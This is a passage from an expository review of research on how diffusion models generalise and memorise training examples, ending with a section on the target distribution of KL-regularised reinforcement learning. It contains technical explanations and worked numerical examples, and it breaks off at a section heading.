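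Lukoianov and colleagues found that the shape of the useful region depends on the dataset. On specialised datasets, it resembled the main directions in which the images vary rather than a square patch. In centred portraits, for example, one eye could be informative about the other. They therefore replaced the square patch with a mask for each pixel. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) explains that the mask comes from that pixel's row of the Wiener filter and selects which pixels to compare. The method still takes a weighted average of training images. Lukoianov and colleagues report that it predicts a trained network's score better than earlier hand-designed formulas. Hunt and colleagues used masks of this kind for three of their four datasets.

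Two findings from the other groups support Lukoianov and colleagues. Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net could use the whole image at every step, but the patch size that matched it best still shrank to 3 by 3. The transformers can combine distant tiles in every layer, but early in training they matched a local formula about as well as the U-Nets did, and convolution cannot explain that match in a transformer.

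The architecture still has a large effect on the images. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started them from the same noise. The standard network, which shrinks the image three times, made fairly realistic new faces. With four shrinking stages it mostly copied training faces, and with two it made badly distorted ones. Using fewer channels (filters per layer) made the faces blurry. Joining opposite edges of the image, instead of surrounding it with zeros, produced images with facial features in the wrong places. These last two changes did not alter the size of the region that each output could depend on, so neither that size nor the dataset can explain their effects.

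The copying result is weak evidence on its own, because the network with a fourth stage may memorise sooner, as wider networks do. Blur and misplaced features are harder to explain by how soon a network memorises. Correlations in the data largely determine which pixels are useful at a given noise level, but the architecture affects whether a network uses them well.

Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks, which have no built-in locality, on 1,000 faces. With 1,000 units in the hidden layer, the network copied its training set, but with 500 or 100 it generated new, less detailed faces. They also fitted polynomials to patches that shrank as the noise decreased, and the resulting images were poor. Locality is therefore not the only way to avoid copying, and it does not guarantee good images.

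Hunt and colleagues' theory adds a possible third influence, the size of the training set. In their theory, as the training set grows from 1,000 to 50,000 images, the critical patch becomes about 25% wider, while the area over which pixels are usefully correlated stays the same. The two widths were very close on the datasets they measured, so a good fit on those datasets cannot show which width networks follow, but comparing networks trained on very different numbers of images could.

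### Attention and consistency across the image

Kamb and Ganguli also compared their formula with a public U-Net that uses attention, keeping the patch sizes from the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Some of the network's images were incoherent and strongly resembled the formula's. Others showed a coherent object and looked little like the formula's. The largest group showed a coherent object and still clearly resembled the formula's images, as if the network had cut the object out of the formula's mosaic and smoothed the background. The r² of 0.77 therefore leaves out much of what makes these images recognisable.

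Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, extend the local theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. If g is the network's output for a patch, the score at position p becomes

g(x[Ωₚ]) + Σ_q α_pq g(x[Ω_q])

where the weight α_pq is large when the outputs for the two patches are similar. The full problem has no simple solution, so Finn and colleagues assume that only the patch with the largest weight counts. They find that the sampler then pulls each patch towards similar training patches, as before, and also towards the best-matching patch elsewhere in the same image. The second pull should make distant parts of an image consistent.

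One test used 2,048 images, each 4 by 4 pixels and divided into four blocks. Each image had its own rule for which colours go together, such as red with green and blue with yellow, and all four blocks had to follow it. Random combinations of colour pairs were consistent across the blocks 5% of the time. A convolutional network that processed each block separately produced consistent images 11% of the time, and adding attention raised this to 64%.

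The experiment shows that attention can enforce a rule across an image when convolution cannot. It gives weaker support to the derivation, which assumes that patches in an image are independent. If they were, there would be no consistency between patches for attention to learn. The 64% also comes from a network with ordinary trainable attention, not the simplified version in the formula. Finn and colleagues present their theory as a first step, and 16-pixel images are much simpler than photographs.

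### Longer training and text prompts

For a network that trains for hundreds of epochs, the local formula describes an early stage well. But it has no variable for training time, so it cannot predict when its agreement with the network will peak or what the network will learn after that. Hunt and colleagues also note that their models cannot represent other preferences that come from architecture or training, such as a preference for linear functions.

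A larger gap is that the local formula doesn't explain how models respond to new text prompts. For class labels in CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, Kamb and Ganguli averaged only over training images with the given label, as in the empirical denoiser. If the same method were used with captions, a caption shared by only a few images would produce a picture built from the patches of those few, and a prompt that matched no caption would leave no images to average. To handle such prompts, as text-to-image models routinely do, the formula would need some measure of similarity between captions and some way of combining their content.

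Many large image generators also remove noise from a compressed version of the image rather than from its pixels. One position in the compressed version can describe a whole block of pixels, so a small patch of it covers a larger part of the image. The good fits reported so far are all for uncompressed images of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

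## What do analyses of a diffusion network's parameters and features add?

Analyses of parameters and features help explain what a network does away from its training examples. The kernel formula can only average stored images, whole or in patches. A network's weights can also represent the directions in which images vary, sums of images, or rules for combining parts. Several accounts based on these correctly predict results that the kernel formula gets wrong. But few of them predict individual images as the patch formula does, and there is little evidence about internal features.

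### Patterns that a denoiser keeps

Kadkhodaie and colleagues, whose networks generated the same face after training on separate sets of photographs, also looked for the preference that made the networks agree. They examined the denoiser's Jacobian, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Its eigenvectors are patterns e_k with a simple property. Adding a little of one to the noisy image adds λ_k times as much of the same pattern to the output. Because these networks have no additive constants, and the Jacobian is roughly symmetric, the whole output is approximately

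D(x) = Σ_k λ_k (e_k · x) e_k

where e_k · x is the amount of pattern e_k in the noisy image x. The network keeps patterns with λ_k near 1 and removes those with λ_k near 0. This is called shrinkage. Both the patterns and the factors depend on the noisy image.

If the clean image contains an amount c of some pattern, the shrinkage factor with the smallest expected error is c²/(c² + σ²). At σ = 0.15, that is 0.98 for c = 1 and 0.10 for c = 0.05. Shrinkage therefore works best when a few patterns make up most of the image, because the denoiser can then discard the other patterns and their noise while losing little of the image.

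For a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth areas. The network shrank the finer waves more. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

The kernel formula predicts a very different Jacobian. For any ideal denoiser, the Jacobian is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x, divided by σ². For the empirical denoiser, those clean images are the training images, and at σ = 0.15 one face would have almost all the weight. The covariance and every λ_k would therefore be close to zero. A small change to the noisy face would barely affect the output, whereas changes along many patterns do affect the trained network's output.

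Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 pictures of disks to test whether networks prefer harmonic patterns even when others would be better. The pictures differed only in the disk's horizontal and vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only the five patterns that correspond to changes in these properties, and its squared error is about 5σ². The network kept those five patterns, but it also kept waves along the edge of the disk and across the background. It kept more of these waves as the noise fell, so its error shrank more slowly than the best denoiser's.

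The error fell at close to the best possible rate on artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, for which mathematicians already knew that harmonic patterns are nearly optimal. The networks did much worse on faces whose pixels had all been rearranged in the same way. Rearranging pixels leaves the distances between images unchanged, so a formula that compares whole images would do equally well on the original and rearranged faces. The patch formula, like the networks, would do worse on the rearranged faces, because neighbouring pixels would no longer be related.

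Diffusion networks can generalise without harmonic patterns. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found these patterns in a standard U-Net but not in a diffusion transformer. The transformer's Jacobian had scattered, sparse patterns whether it was trained on 10 or 100,000 images. Yet with 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the gap between denoising errors on training and test images was smaller for the transformer than for the U-Net.

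An and colleagues found that the transformer's attention became more local as its training set grew. When they restricted attention to small windows in the first six of its twelve layers, the gap narrowed on six datasets. The generated images also improved in quality with 10,000 training images, but their quality stayed the same or got slightly worse with 100,000. An intervention on several datasets therefore supports locality, while harmonic patterns seem to be a feature of convolutional networks. Marion and Wu point out that researchers still do not know how such architectural preferences interact with limited capacity and the effects of training.

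### One Gaussian for the whole dataset

A simpler account uses only the mean μ of the training images and their covariance. If the data were Gaussian, the best denoiser would be

D(x) = μ + Σ_k [v_k / (v_k + σ²)] (u_k · (x − μ)) u_k

where the u_k are the principal components, the main directions in which the training images vary, and v_k is the variance along each. This is shrinkage again, but in a basis that is the same for every noisy image, so the denoiser is linear apart from the constant μ. Each component takes shape mostly when σ is near √v_k. In photographs, layout and broad areas of colour vary most, so they appear before fine detail.

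Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, compared this formula with three published networks trained on small photographs. At noise levels above 1.08, the formula accounted for over 99% of the learned score. However, any candidate formula would account for most of the score at high noise, because most of it is −x/σ², a term they all share.

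Wang and Vastola's comparison of sampling runs is better evidence. Starting from the same noise, sampling with the Gaussian formula stayed close to the CIFAR-10 network's path until the noise level σ fell to about 1.9. Sampling with the empirical score left that path earlier, at a σ of about 15, and its final images were less like the network's. The Gaussian formula predicted the layout and colours of individual images, but not their edges and textures. Wang and Vastola could also replace the first 15–30% of the sampling steps with the formula and still get high-quality images.

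At very high noise, however, the match does not distinguish learning from storage. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) proves that the best denoiser becomes nearly linear as σ grows, both for the true distribution and for a finite training set. For example, the training points −1 and +1 have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Gaussian formula gives x/(1 + σ²), while the kernel formula gives tanh(x/σ²). The estimates are close at σ = 3 and x = 3 (0.30 and 0.32), but they differ enough at σ = 0.5 and x = 0.5 (0.40 and 0.96) to distinguish the two theories.

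In *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, Li, Dai and Qu fitted a linear function to a trained denoiser's outputs at these lower noise levels and found that the function nearly matched the Gaussian formula. Between σ = 0.1 and 20, where most of the image content forms, the network was clearly nonlinear, but the fitted function and the Gaussian formula were both closer to it than the empirical denoiser was.

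The fitted function's match with the Gaussian formula is expected of any well-trained denoiser. The ideal estimate differs from the clean image only by an error uncorrelated with x, so a linear regression on x gives the same coefficients for both. It is more informative that linear functions fitted much worse when the network had memorised a training set of 68 or 1,094 photographs. The kernel formula does not explain why a network that generalises is closer to linear than one that copies.

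A linear denoiser cannot be the whole explanation either, because it can only generate a Gaussian distribution. Levine and Weiss constructed one dataset with two clusters and another with three, but gave both the same mean and covariance, so a linear denoiser cannot distinguish them.

Wang and Vastola also tested formulas between the Gaussian and kernel formulas by sorting the training images into clusters and fitting a Gaussian to each. One cluster gives the Gaussian formula, and one cluster per image gives the kernel formula. At low noise, the formula matched a CIFAR-10 network better as the number of clusters rose to about 100, then worse as it rose further. The network had learned more than a single covariance for the whole dataset, but it had not kept every example separate.

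### Sums of training points

At low noise, the loss in practice barely restricts what a network does far from its training examples. Training uses a finite number of noisy copies, nearly all close to an original, and many functions can map every copy back to its original exactly. In *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025) study a small network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. They examine the function this network represents if it fits all the copies with the smallest possible weights, a condition that stands in for weight decay.

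The problem of finding the smallest-weight network can be solved exactly when the training set consists of the origin and points in perpendicular directions from it. For example, if the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network must map every input within a distance ρ of a training point to that point, the smallest-weight network treats each coordinate separately. Its output for a coordinate is 0 below ρ and 1 above 1 − ρ, and increases linearly in between. The point (1, 1) is not in the training set, but the network returns it unchanged because both coordinates are above 1 − ρ.

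Suppose that ρ starts at 0.1 and shrinks to zero in proportion to the noise. The result depends on where the sampler enters this low-noise phase:

| Start | Smallest-weight network | Kernel formula |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −0.3) | (1, 0), a training point | (1, 0) |
| (1.5, 1.2) | (1, 1), a sum of training points | (1, 0) |
| (1.5, 0.6) | (1, 0.625), on an edge of the square | (1, 0) |

In the last case, the second coordinate drifts towards 1, but the drift is proportional to ρ and dies out before the point reaches the corner. Zeno and colleagues prove that, with more training points, the sampler likewise ends on a corner of a many-dimensional box or elsewhere on its boundary. The box's corners are all possible sums of training points.

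They tested this by training networks on 30 perpendicular points in 30 dimensions. At one low noise level, 98.6% of the sums of two training points were stable, as were about a quarter of the sums of four. Complete sampling runs ended most often on training points, but many ended on sums or elsewhere on the boundary. With ordinary training and no weight decay, no runs ended on sums, which supports the explanation that small weights produce them. Networks trained on larger sets produced fewer copies of training points.

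The result shows that a network can fit its noisy training data perfectly and still generate something new. It does not explain how diffusion models generate realistic photographs, because adding two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, and the exact solution requires one hidden layer and special arrangements of the data. Zeno and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may add features instead of pixels, which could combine objects from different pictures, but they do not test this.

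### Learning nested rules

The parts of a new image must also belong together. To study how a network learns which combinations are allowed, researchers use the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates artificial strings by applying production rules at several levels. In a small example, A becomes BC or CB, B becomes xy or yy, and C becomes zx or zz. These rules allow eight strings, including xyzx. The string xzzx breaks a low-level rule, because no symbol produces xz. The string xyyy consists of two legal pairs but breaks the top-level rule, because A never becomes BB.

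In the full model, each of v symbols at one level can become any of m different groups of s symbols at the next, and no two symbols share a group. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) uses v = 6, m = 4, s = 2 and four levels of rules, which gives strings of 16 symbols. The rules allow about 6.44 billion strings, and training on 20,000 of them is enough for the network to generalise.

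Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, explain why so few are enough. The network has to discover that groups such as xy and yy are interchangeable, and it can do so because they occur next to the same neighbours. This takes more data at higher levels, where the statistical link between distant symbols is weaker. At level ℓ, counted from the bottom, the link has a typical size of 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)), and P training strings measure it with an error of about 1/√(v²mP). The link becomes detectable when the two are equal, which gives

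P ≈ v m^(ℓ+1)

For the lowest level, the training data only needs to include the legal groups, which takes about vm strings. With the values above, and ignoring constants, the four levels need about 24, 384, 1,536 and 6,144 strings. Adding a fifth level would double the length of the strings and quadruple the data needed, while the number of legal strings would rise to about 3 × 10^19.

Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets on sets of different sizes and checked whether the generated strings obeyed the rules at each level. As in Garnier-Brun and colleagues' experiment, the networks learned low-level rules first. The amount of data needed to learn each level grew with m roughly as predicted. As the training set grew, the networks' internal activations stopped distinguishing between interchangeable groups, first at low levels and then at higher ones, as the explanation requires.

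A kernel formula that compares whole strings never produces a new legal string. The patch formula can, but if the symbols are independent, its critical patch length grows only as ln n, so going from 20,000 to 80,000 strings would lengthen the patch by 14%. With m = 4 and s = 2, the hierarchical account predicts that the same fourfold increase doubles the length over which a string is coherent.

Diffusion models trained on real text and images also produce output that is coherent over longer distances as training continues. Favero and colleagues trained a text diffusion model with 165 million weights. After a billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), it combined words correctly over short stretches but did not write coherent sentences. After ten billion, the coherent stretches were longer. An ImageNet network produced textures before recognisable objects. These experiments support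 the order of learning, but they can't test the formula for the amount of data, because nobody knows the values of v, m and s for photographs or English. The patch theory also predicts that local structure will be better than global structure, so the order alone is weak evidence for nested rules.

### Activations for copied and new images

Researchers have also examined networks' internal activations and found that they contain enough information to classify and segment images. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) studied the 512 channels in the middle of a U-Net trained without labels on small ImageNet images, averaging each channel's activation over all positions. Some channels were active for most images, while others responded to only a few, such as images of dog faces, birds on branches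 or regular grids.

They then took an image from outside the training set, recorded its 512 averages, and generated new images while repeatedly adjusting the noisy picture until its averages matched. The results resembled the original in layout and detail but were not identical to it. Images with similar averages also looked alike, though groups of such images only partly matched object categories. The averages therefore contain much information about the image. But the researchers adjusted the picture to match the averages and did not change the activations directly, so the experiment does not show what each channel contributes to the output.

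Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, link a denoiser's activations to whether it copies training images. They analyse a denoiser with one hidden layer, trained on data in well-separated clusters. If there are at least as many hidden units as training images, the loss has a local minimum at which each image has its own unit, whose weights are a scaled copy of that image. A noisy version of the image then activates almost only that unit. If images far outnumber units, the loss has a local minimum at which the weights represent the main directions of variation within each cluster, and a typical image activates several units. When some images are duplicated many times, one network can store those images and learn the statistics of the rest.

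The theorem proves that such solutions exist but not that training finds them. Small networks did behave as predicted, however. Their weights showed the individual faces after training on five faces, and more general patterns after training on 10,000. A single network can therefore store examples in one part and learned statistics in another. The part that stores duplicates fits the kernel account, and the rest resembles Wang and Vastola's clusters.

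In larger networks, Zhang and colleagues used the standard deviation of activation across units to measure how unevenly it was spread. A randomly chosen copy had a higher standard deviation than a randomly chosen new image 98.7% of the time for Stable Diffusion v1.4, 99.5% for a diffusion transformer and 99.8% for EDM on CIFAR-10. The method does not need the prompt.

The test sets contained equal numbers of copies and new images, but copies are rare in ordinary use. For Stable Diffusion, the detector caught 96% of copies and wrongly flagged 1% of new images. If one output in 1,000 were a copy, only about 9% of the flagged images would be copies. The detector identifies copies after the network has made them and does not predict which noise or prompt will produce one.

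Zhang and colleagues also changed Stable Diffusion's activations directly. They averaged the activations for images in a chosen style and added a multiple of this average while the network generated another image. As they increased the multiple, new images moved gradually towards the style, while memorised images hardly changed at first and then changed abruptly. One would expect this if a memorised image depends on a few strongly active units. The experiment is the most direct evidence here that internal features affect the output, but the results can be used to predict only whether an edit will change an image gradually or abruptly, not which image will result.

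## Which training examples are memorised first?

Two results from 2026 give opposite answers. In June, Merger and Goldt derived from kernel density estimation that a diffusion model copies the examples with too few others near them, and trained networks did the same. In May, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues reported that networks first copy examples made of common parts. Both could be true, because the two groups varied different properties of the examples and measured copying differently. But their results also disagree for the same collection of faces, and no experiment has yet explained why.

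### Examples with few neighbours

Where many bumps of a kernel density estimate overlap, a noisy point could have come from several training examples, so the best denoiser returns a weighted average of them. Near an isolated bump, it returns almost exactly the one example there. For instance, with training points 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a noise level of σ = 1, the best denoiser returns 2.50 for a noisy reading of 3, which is not a training point, and 10.00 for a reading of 10. The same formula can therefore copy isolated examples while generalising where examples are close together.

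Merger and Goldt turn this into a criterion. Let p(x) be the probability that a fresh draw from the true distribution lands within one bandwidth of x. With d coordinates and n = exp(αd) training examples, they prove that for large d the estimate around x breaks up into isolated training examples if

ln p(x) / d < −α

Multiplying by d and exponentiating gives p(x) < 1/n, so we expect fewer than one training example within a bandwidth of x. With 1,000 examples, a region where p is 1/100 contains about ten of them, and a region where p is 1/100,000 almost certainly contains none. With a million examples, the sparser region also contains about ten. Copying should therefore disappear from dense regions first as the training set grows.

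The criterion applies to a fixed bandwidth. If the bandwidth shrinks to zero, every region fails it. The criterion gives an order of memorisation only if we assume that a network in training resembles an estimate whose bandwidth gradually shrinks. Isolated examples would then be the first to separate from the rest.

To test the theory, Merger and Goldt trained U-Nets for a million steps on subsets of CIFAR-10 and generated 4,000 images from each. They measured the sparsity around a training image by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. For each generated image, they computed log(d₂/d₁), where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images. A large value means that the generated image is much closer to one training image than to any other. This value rose with sparsity for generated images but stayed nearly flat for held-out photographs.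 Greyscale CelebA faces gave similar results.

The pattern also held for whole classes. The networks copied cars and trucks more than aeroplanes and ships, which vary less and often have blue backgrounds. They also copied faces with hats more than faces without, which vary less. In a mixture of handwritten digits and photographs, they copied the digits less because the digits are more uniform.

However, these measures are biased towards the theory. Suppose a network reproduces every training image with an error of 1. If the second-nearest training image is 10 away, the ratio d₁/d₂ is 0.1 and the output counts as a copy. If it is only 2 away, the ratio is 0.5 and the output doesn't count, even though the reproduction is just as good. Held-out photographs can't correct for this, because they are not reproductions of anything. Merger and Goldt note that networks may not compare images by pixel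 distance, and that copying changed gradually with sparsity, whereas their theorem predicts a sharp threshold.

### Strings made of common parts

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used the Random Hierarchy Model, which builds strings from nested production rules, and made some rules more common than others. For example, the four alternatives for each symbol at one chosen level could have probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The training set contained 20,000 distinct strings of 16 symbols, so duplicates could not affect the result.

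The researchers trained networks with 25 million and 409 million weights. At each checkpoint they generated 100,000 strings and noted which training strings appeared for the first time. Strings made of common parts appeared earlier, and the average time of first appearance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the string's probability. Coincidence cannot explain this, because with the unequal rules one level below the top, a network that had learnt the true distribution perfectly would have only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of producing any particular one of the most common strings at a given checkpoint.

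The one exception was when the unequal rules were at the very top of the hierarchy, where common strings had no clear advantage. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this is because a network learns a symbol from how its parts correlate with their surroundings, and the top symbol has no surroundings.

The networks also copied parts before they copied whole strings. A half-string that occurs in the training set may simply be legal, so the researchers estimated the excess:

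λ = (c − f) / (1 − f)

Here c is the share of generated half-strings that occur in the training set, and f is the share of all legal half-strings that do. If f is 0.30 and c is 0.65, then λ is 0.5, as if the network copied half the time and sampled fairly the other half. This excess rose before complete copies appeared, and rose fastest for the most common rule.

As copying began, the networks used the most common rule too often and the rarer ones too rarely. The KL divergence between the generated and training distributions of rules rose, and the share of legal strings temporarily fell. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call this overproduction "slop". They suspect that the network takes capacity away from rare rules to store examples. The test loss generally started to rise before the overproduction did, so stopping training early can avoid the problem, but the gap between the two is sometimes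 small. Smaller networks, which people often choose to limit copying, stayed in this phase for longer.

### Can both results be true?

For the strings, there is little conflict because almost all are isolated. Each string has 24 legal neighbours that differ from it by one rule at the lowest level. In the setting used for the coincidence estimate above, the chance that any of these neighbours is in the training set is only about 1 in 3,600, even for one of the most common strings. The experiment therefore varied how common the parts were while isolation stayed nearly constant. Merger and Goldt sorted images by isolation and did not control for how common their parts were. A network that has already learned the common half-strings only has to learn which ones go together, so it could memorise a string made of common parts sooner than an equally isolated string made of rare parts.

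The results on faces are harder to reconcile. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 CelebA faces and estimated how common each face's combination of 38 labelled attributes was. The network copied faces with common combinations earlier. Only about 5% of CelebA faces wear hats, so this result is the opposite of Merger and Goldt's, and a difference between images and strings cannot explain the conflict. They found this order even though they counted copies with the one-third test, which more readily counts isolated images as copies.

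One possible explanation is timing. Merger and Goldt examined networks after a million steps, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded first appearances. Common examples might be memorised more at the start and isolated ones more later. Evidence from tables of personal records suggests that the order does not reverse completely. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model*, found that a small fraction of rows accounts for much of the copying, and that a network starts to copy these rows slightly earlier than the others. When they removed the most-copied 10% of rows and trained again, the share of copies fell from 31% to 19%, compared with 26% after removing rows at random. In their data, the rows copied earlier were also copied most overall, although they did not set out to separate isolated rows from typical ones.

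A better explanation is that the two measurements differ. Merger and Goldt's dominance score averages over the generated images that land nearest to a given training image, so it measures how closely the network follows that image once the sampler is nearby and does not depend on how often the sampler gets there. When a copy first appears depends on both. Suppose 5 outputs land near a face with a hat and 40% of them are copies, while 20 land near a typical face and 20% of them are copies. That gives two copies of the face with a hat and four of the typical face, so the typical face will probably appear first despite its lower rate of copying. It is plausible that more outputs land near typical faces, because the CelebA network also went through a phase of overproducing common attributes.

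### Stored but never generated

A network can also store an example that it almost never generates. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, test for storage by fixing the noise level, starting from an image and repeatedly feeding the denoiser its own output. They record the highest noise level at which the image survives. For the exact kernel formula, if an example makes up a small share θ of the training set and all the other data lie at a distance r, this level is approximately

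r / √(2 ln(1/θ))

Doubling a picture's distance from the other training pictures doubles the noise level at which the exact denoising formula singles it out. Doubling the number of copies of a picture that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training set raises that noise level by only 4%. How often the formula generates the picture depends only on the number of copies.

They checked this by adding pictures from four sources to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The least unusual were ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, and the most unusual were coloured handwritten digits. Each added picture occurred between 1 and 32 times in the training set. In 100,000 generated images, added pictures from every source appeared only if they had occurred at least about eight times in training. The storage test also needed about eight copies to detect ordinary photographs, but only one to detect coloured digits. Among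 the added pictures that the networks never generated, the test flagged 88% of the digits and 26% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 5% expected by chance.

This experiment is good evidence that isolation makes an example easier to store but does little to make the network generate it. It also shows that these networks were far from the empirical score. In 100,000 samples, that score would have generated about nine copies of even a picture that occurred only once in the training set. Coverage may therefore predict which pictures a network stores, while having common parts may predict which ones it generates first. López Amado and colleagues did not vary how common the parts of a picture were, so only the claim about coverage has direct support.

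### Directions that freeze and classes that vary

*Losing dimensions* describes memorisation as a gradual process in which the output loses its directions of variation one by one, whereas the discussion so far has treated each example as either memorised or not. To count these directions, the researchers move a point slightly along each one at very low noise and check whether the score pushes it back. On five image collections, the count was stable with around 10,000 training images or more, fell smoothly as the training set shrank from 10,000 to 1,000, and was close to zero for smaller sets. An abrupt change from generalising to copying would have produced a sudden drop.

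In an artificial dataset, points varied in 7 of 30 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in two of them and 0.3 in the other five. As the noise fell, a network trained on 500 points first recovered all seven directions, then lost the two widest and kept the other five. The theory explains this using the noise level σ_c at which a few examples take over the kernel average at x. For flat Gaussian data with variance vᵢ along direction i, and with ln n large compared with d, it gives

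σ_c⁴ = (½ Σᵢ vᵢ² + Σᵢ vᵢ xᵢ²) / (2 ln n)

With the variances above, σ_c is about 35% higher for a point two standard deviations out along a wide direction than for a point the same number of standard deviations out along a narrow one. Points far out along a wide direction have few neighbours, so the formula agrees with Merger and Goldt.

A low count can occur without overfitting. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, distinguish a model that varies in fewer directions than the true distribution, which is overfitting, from one that correctly learns a distribution with little variation. A prompt that gives the title of a famous artwork leaves little to vary, so even a perfect model would reproduce the artwork. A comparison of isolated and typical examples therefore has to account for how often a correct model would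 produce each.

Variation also affects which classes networks memorise first. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses the random-features network that Bonnaire and colleagues used, but with data from two Gaussian clusters. The network learns and memorises the wider cluster first. Class imbalance can reverse either order, because the network takes longer to learn a class with fewer examples but memorises it sooner. Changing the proportions to bring the learning times together therefore pushes the memorisation times apart, and no single stopping time suits both classes.

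They tested this on pictures of clothing, pairing sneakers, the least varied class, with each of the other nine. In balanced pairs, the network tended to memorise sneakers later if the other class was more varied. This is evidence that isolation affects the order of memorisation during training, as well as the results of fully trained networks. The one-third test again makes copies from a varied class easier to detect, but the calculation for Gaussian clusters gives the same order without that test.

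### Separating the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary isolation and typicality independently. The Random Hierarchy Model suits this because its rules are known. One could choose some test strings made of common parts and others made of rare parts, then give half of each group close neighbours by adding strings that differ from them in one lowest-level rule. One would also have to adjust the rest of the training set to keep the overall frequency of every rule the same.

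Copying should be measured against what the network would have generated anyway. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, define the memorisation of an example as

E[log p_with(x) − log p_without(x)]

where the two probabilities come from networks trained with and without x, and the average is over training runs. Suppose training on a common string raises its probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and training on a rare one raises its probability from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁶. The common string appears ten times as often, but the rare string has the higher memorisation score, 11.5 against 6.9. Leaving out a different random half of the test strings in each of many training runs would provide both kinds of network.

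One would record exact copies, this score, and whether the network can restore each heavily damaged string, at every checkpoint until copying is nearly complete. If coverage determines the order, isolated strings (those without neighbours) should come first on all three measures, however common their parts are. If common parts determine it, strings made of common parts should come first, whether or not they have neighbours. If storage and generation follow different rules, the network should restore isolated strings first but generate strings made of common parts first. If the disagreement is only about timing, strings made of common parts should lead at early checkpoints and isolated strings should overtake them later.

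## In what sense does reinforcement learning fit a target distribution?

Reinforcement learning fits a target distribution when its objective penalises departures from a reference policy. The target is the optimal policy for that objective, which is given by a short formula, and training moves the network towards it. The formula contains no stored examples, and it does not determine how the trained network acts in new situations.

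### Deriving the target

Developers often train language models this way. They start from a model that already writes fluent text, the reference policy π_ref, and give each answer y a reward r(y). For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a distribution

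π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in J, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising the KL divergence from π to π*. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity, stating that a policy falls short of the maximum J by β times its divergence from the target. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula for the optimum to control theory in the 2000s and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

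Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One is wrong and earns 0, and the other two are right and earn 1 each.

| Policy | Wrong | Right, common | Right, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With β = 0.5, each right answer's weight is multiplied by exp(2) = 7.4 before normalisation. The target scores 0.63 on the objective. A policy that always gives the common right answer gets the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.60, so it scores 0.40, no better than the reference policy.

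### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the target as a posterior over answers, not over the network's weights. The reference policy is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood.

We can subtract 1 from every reward in the example without changing the target. The likelihood factors are then exp(−2) = 0.135 for the wrong answer and 1 for the right ones, so we can read each as the probability that the answer passes a test. Conditioning the reference policy on a pass gives 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21 again. We could therefore sample the target without training, by drawing answers from the reference model and discarding those that fail.

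The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty has this form, but the programmer partly chooses the "evidence" by setting β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings.

They also call the posterior "non-parametric", as does *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Here the term means only that the posterior is the optimum over all distributions, so the network may be unable to represent it.

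### What the reference policy settles

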